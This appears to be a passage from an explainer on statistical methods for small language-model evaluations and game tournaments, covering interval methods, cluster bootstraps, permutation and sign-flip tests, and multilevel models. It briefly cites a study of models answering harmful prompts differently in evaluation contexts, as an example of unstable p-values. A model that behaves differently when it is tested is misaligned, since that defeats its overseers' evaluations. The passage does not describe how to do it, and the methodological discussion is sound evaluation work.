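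The third alternative is a Bayesian *credible interval*. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which true win rates seem plausible before the match, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. The probability of six wins in a row is θ⁶ for a true win rate θ, so the updated distribution is proportional to θ⁶, and the probability that the true rate is below x is x⁷. The middle 95% lies between the points where x⁷ is 0.025 and 0.975:

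0.025^(1/7) = 0.590 and 0.975^(1/7) = 0.996.

The 95% credible interval for a 6–0 record is therefore about 59% to 99.6%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true win rate, if the prior is right.

| Score | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% | 59% to 99.6% |
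| 5–1 | 54% to 113% | 44% to 97% | 36% to 99.6% | 42% to 96% |
| 3–3 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 81% | 12% to 88% | 18% to 82% |

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 sets. They measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. At small sample sizes, coverage was far below the stated level for the normal approximation and for the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to the stated level at every sample size.

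The charts show the results, but the averages for independent games can also be calculated exactly from the set-up. A normal-approximation interval meant to cover the true value 95% of the time covers it about 50% of the time with three games and 77% with ten. The table gives the figures for six games.

| Method | Average coverage of a 95% interval from six games |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 68% |
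| Wilson | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% |

The Bayesian intervals' average coverage must be 95% because the test draws true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals use as a prior. Coverage can be lower for a particular model. If A's true win rate is 97%, only the interval for a 6–0 record contains that rate. A wins all six games in 83% of matches, so coverage is 83%, compared with only 17% for the normal approximation.

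Bowyer and colleagues also tested true rates that did not match the prior. When those rates were mostly near 50%, the Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, but more data soon corrected this.

With few games, the choice of prior can change the conclusion. A uniform prior gives a 6–0 winner a 99.2% probability of being the better player. Someone who expected the two models to be close might use a prior that puts 95% of its weight on win rates between about 29% and 71%. With that prior, the same result gives an 88.5% probability and a win-rate interval from 43% to 79%. Neither answer is wrong after six games, so a researcher who reports one should state the prior and show the result under a different one.

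For two separate sets of games, Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that one true rate is higher than the other. For the model that won 8 of 10 games with aggressive instructions and 3 of 10 with cautious ones, uniform priors give a 98.5% probability that the aggressive instructions are better, while Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.070. Fisher's test is more conservative because it matches a Bayesian calculation with extreme priors, a result Bowyer and colleagues credit to Altham (1969).

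### Grouped and paired results

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups of five, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups. Miller's clustered standard errors did not give correct coverage when there were few groups. A large total number of questions does little to fix this, so the nuclear crisis tournament doesn't meet the standard of a few hundred observations, even though it has 329 turns.

With two groups, the clustered formula can wrongly give a standard error of zero. This happens if a model answers four of five questions correctly in both groups, because each group's deviations then add up to zero. The spread between groups is also hard to estimate from only a few groups. Even if group averages were normally distributed, a 95% interval based on the clustered formula would contain the true value only about 60% of the time with two groups, 87% with six, 93% with 20 and 94% with 60.

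In the paired simulations, two models answered the same questions, and the correlation between their results varied from one set to the next. The normal approximation and the bootstrap again performed badly at small sample sizes. Suppose that A wins every deal that B wins, and that A wins and B loses on 20% of all deals. Over ten shared deals, there is an 11% chance that their records are identical. Every difference is then zero, so the paired interval is a single point at zero, although A is better. In this example, the interval contains the true difference about 89% of the time.

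Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had correct coverage for grouped data at every sample size. But Bowyer and colleagues did not test the corrections economists use for a small number of groups, and they write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. One simple correction is to reduce each game to one number and use Student's t distribution, which allows for a poorly estimated spread. The invented tournament of six games shows how much the methods can disagree.

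| Method | 95% interval for the share of aggressive turns |
|---|---|
| 60 independent turns | 37% to 63% |
| Clustered standard error, normal approximation | 25% to 75% |
| Resampling whole games | about 25% to 75% |
| Six game averages, t distribution | 14% to 86% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' model for groups | about 27% to 73% |

### Resampling whole games

A *cluster bootstrap* draws games at random with replacement from those played, until it has as many as the original tournament had. It keeps all the turns of each drawn game together, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method.

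Resampling works for almost any statistic, including ratings. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used Bradley-Terry ratings to compare four models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, which came in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the intervals 11 to 27% wider. The most common ranking was still the same in all 10,000 resamples.

With few games, a cluster bootstrap has few distinct resamples to draw. Six games allow 462 and three allow only ten. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of how models search for solutions, had 24 problems that were relabelled versions of just three, and states that three groups would be too few for a bootstrap. The bootstrap also can't produce an outcome that never occurred, so every resample of a 6–0 match is another 6–0 and the interval again has zero width.

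Rare behaviour causes a related problem. If a model bluffed in one game out of six, about a third of the resamples will contain no bluffing. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar problem with 20 test items. An effect on harmful answers had p = 0.025 by the ordinary method but 0.18 by the cluster bootstrap. In a few resamples, the harmful answers hardly varied, which made the standard errors unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. That is reasonable, but a finding that is significant under only one of two plausible methods needs more data.

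A *wild cluster bootstrap* is usually better for tests with few groups. It fits a model in which the effect is zero, then randomly flips the signs of the model's errors, with one flip for each group. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied it to 22 groups of results, and the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The finding was still significant, but one with an initial p-value of 0.01 might not have been after a similar correction. With six games, there are only 64 patterns of flips, so p can't be lower than about 0.03.

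Recommendations differ on how many groups make such corrections unnecessary. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns* suggests about 30, and *GYROval* about 50. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) shows how to report results from fewer. It tests models on 15 tasks with five attempts each and resamples whole tasks, noting that intervals based on individual attempts would typically be about 1.5 times narrower. It also checks its regression results against a t distribution for 15 groups and calls its intervals approximate.

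### Reshuffling at the level of the condition

A permutation test should reshuffle labels at the level where the researcher assigned them. Suppose the model in the invented tournament had aggressive instructions in its first three games and cautious ones in the other three, and played aggressively on 24 of 30 turns under the aggressive instructions and 6 of 30 under the cautious ones. Fisher's exact test on the 60 turns gives p = 0.000006, because it reshuffles the instructions turn by turn. But each game had one set of instructions throughout, and reshuffling whole games gives p = 0.10, the same as for the change from 3–0 to 0–3 in the nuclear tournament.

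This test could not have given a significant result with six games split three and three. A t-test on the six game averages gives p = 0.002, but it assumes that the averages are normally distributed, and six games are too few to confirm that. With four games under each set of instructions, complete separation would give p = 2/70, or 0.029, without that assumption.

For paired games, the equivalent is a *sign-flip test*. If two models are equally good, the difference between their results on a shared deal is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. A significant result requires at least six pairs.

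In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used this test on 74 pairs of games. They trained a model to play the villagers in Werewolf, who must find the werewolves hidden among them, and compared it with the untrained version. Both games in a pair had the same game identifier and the same opposing model. Raters who didn't know which version was playing scored each game from 1 to 5 on five scales. The researchers computed the p-values from 50,000 random sets of flips.

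| Scale | Trained version higher | Tied | Lower | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 42 | 25 | 7 | below 0.0001 |
| Reading other players | 32 | 34 | 8 | below 0.0001 |
| Influence and coordination | 45 | 22 | 7 | below 0.0001 |
| Strategic correctness | 42 | 30 | 2 | below 0.0001 |
| Human-like play | – | – | – | 0.067 |

The game is a sensible unit here, and the first four results would remain clearly significant after a correction for five tests. Zhang and colleagues are careful with the fifth, writing only that the change didn't reach significance. Playing more pairs might show that the training made the model's play slightly more human-like.

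The sign-flip test treats the 74 pairs as independent, but they involved only five opposing models. For a claim about new opponents, each opponent is one observation, and with five observations the test can't give a p-value below 0.06. The raters may be a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues call this a human evaluation, but as a check they removed the 15 pairs played against Qwen3.7-Plus to rule out overlap with their "scalable evaluator". This suggests that Qwen3.7-Plus rated the pairs. If one model rated every pair and preferred the trained version's style, it would favour that version repeatedly, and the sign-flip test could not distinguish that preference from better play.

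### Multilevel models

A *multilevel model* jointly estimates the overall rate and the variation between games. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each game has its own rate of aggressive turns, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how tightly the games cluster around the overall rate, and the correlation between turns in the same game is 1/(d + 1). The data and the priors determine which combinations of d and the overall rate are plausible.

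Multilevel models can account for opponents, scenarios and games together, which simple formulas do badly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a non-Bayesian version gives the same results as Miller's paired and clustered formulas when comparing two language models, and that it extends to any number of them. *HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is software that fits Bayesian versions to evaluation logs. It is meant for users who have already explored the data and possible statistical models.

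With few games, the data give little information about how much games differ, so the prior for d matters. Bowyer and colleagues' prior gives a 50% chance that the correlation within a group is above 0.59 and less than a 2% chance that it is below 0.2. That may suit a model that uses one strategy for a whole game. If turns are only weakly related, the prior will make the intervals too wide until there are enough games to outweigh it. A prior concentrated near zero correlation would make the intervals narrower, and could produce the same interval as treating the 60 turns as independent.

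The model must also include the right groups. A model with a level for games but not for scenarios will still treat three games of the same crisis as independent.

### What a report of a small tournament should state

Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the number of groups next to each score, with the standard error in brackets. For comparisons between models, he adds the average difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between their scores. In a small tournament, an interval from one of the methods above should replace the standard error, because readers will otherwise double it and get the normal approximation. Games also need some details that question-and-answer tests don't:

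- the number of models, scenarios, deals, games and turns, and which of these the analysis counts as one observation
- the full win-loss record for each pair of models, split by role and condition
- who chose the number of games, when, and whether anyone looked at the results before deciding to stop
- how many games the researchers excluded, and how many moves the program made because a model gave no valid answer
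- which settings, deals or random seeds the games shared
- the method behind each interval, including the prior if there is one
- how many comparisons the researchers made, and which ones they chose in advance
- the smallest difference the tournament had a good chance of detecting

Publishing the log of every game lets readers regroup the results and check the choice of unit themselves.

A report on a short match can cover most of this in a few sentences, for example: "A won five of six games against B (95% Wilson interval for its win rate: 44% to 97%). We fixed the number of games in advance, used a different deal for each, and excluded none. All moves were valid. If A's true win rate were 70%, a six-game match would give a significant result only 12% of the time."
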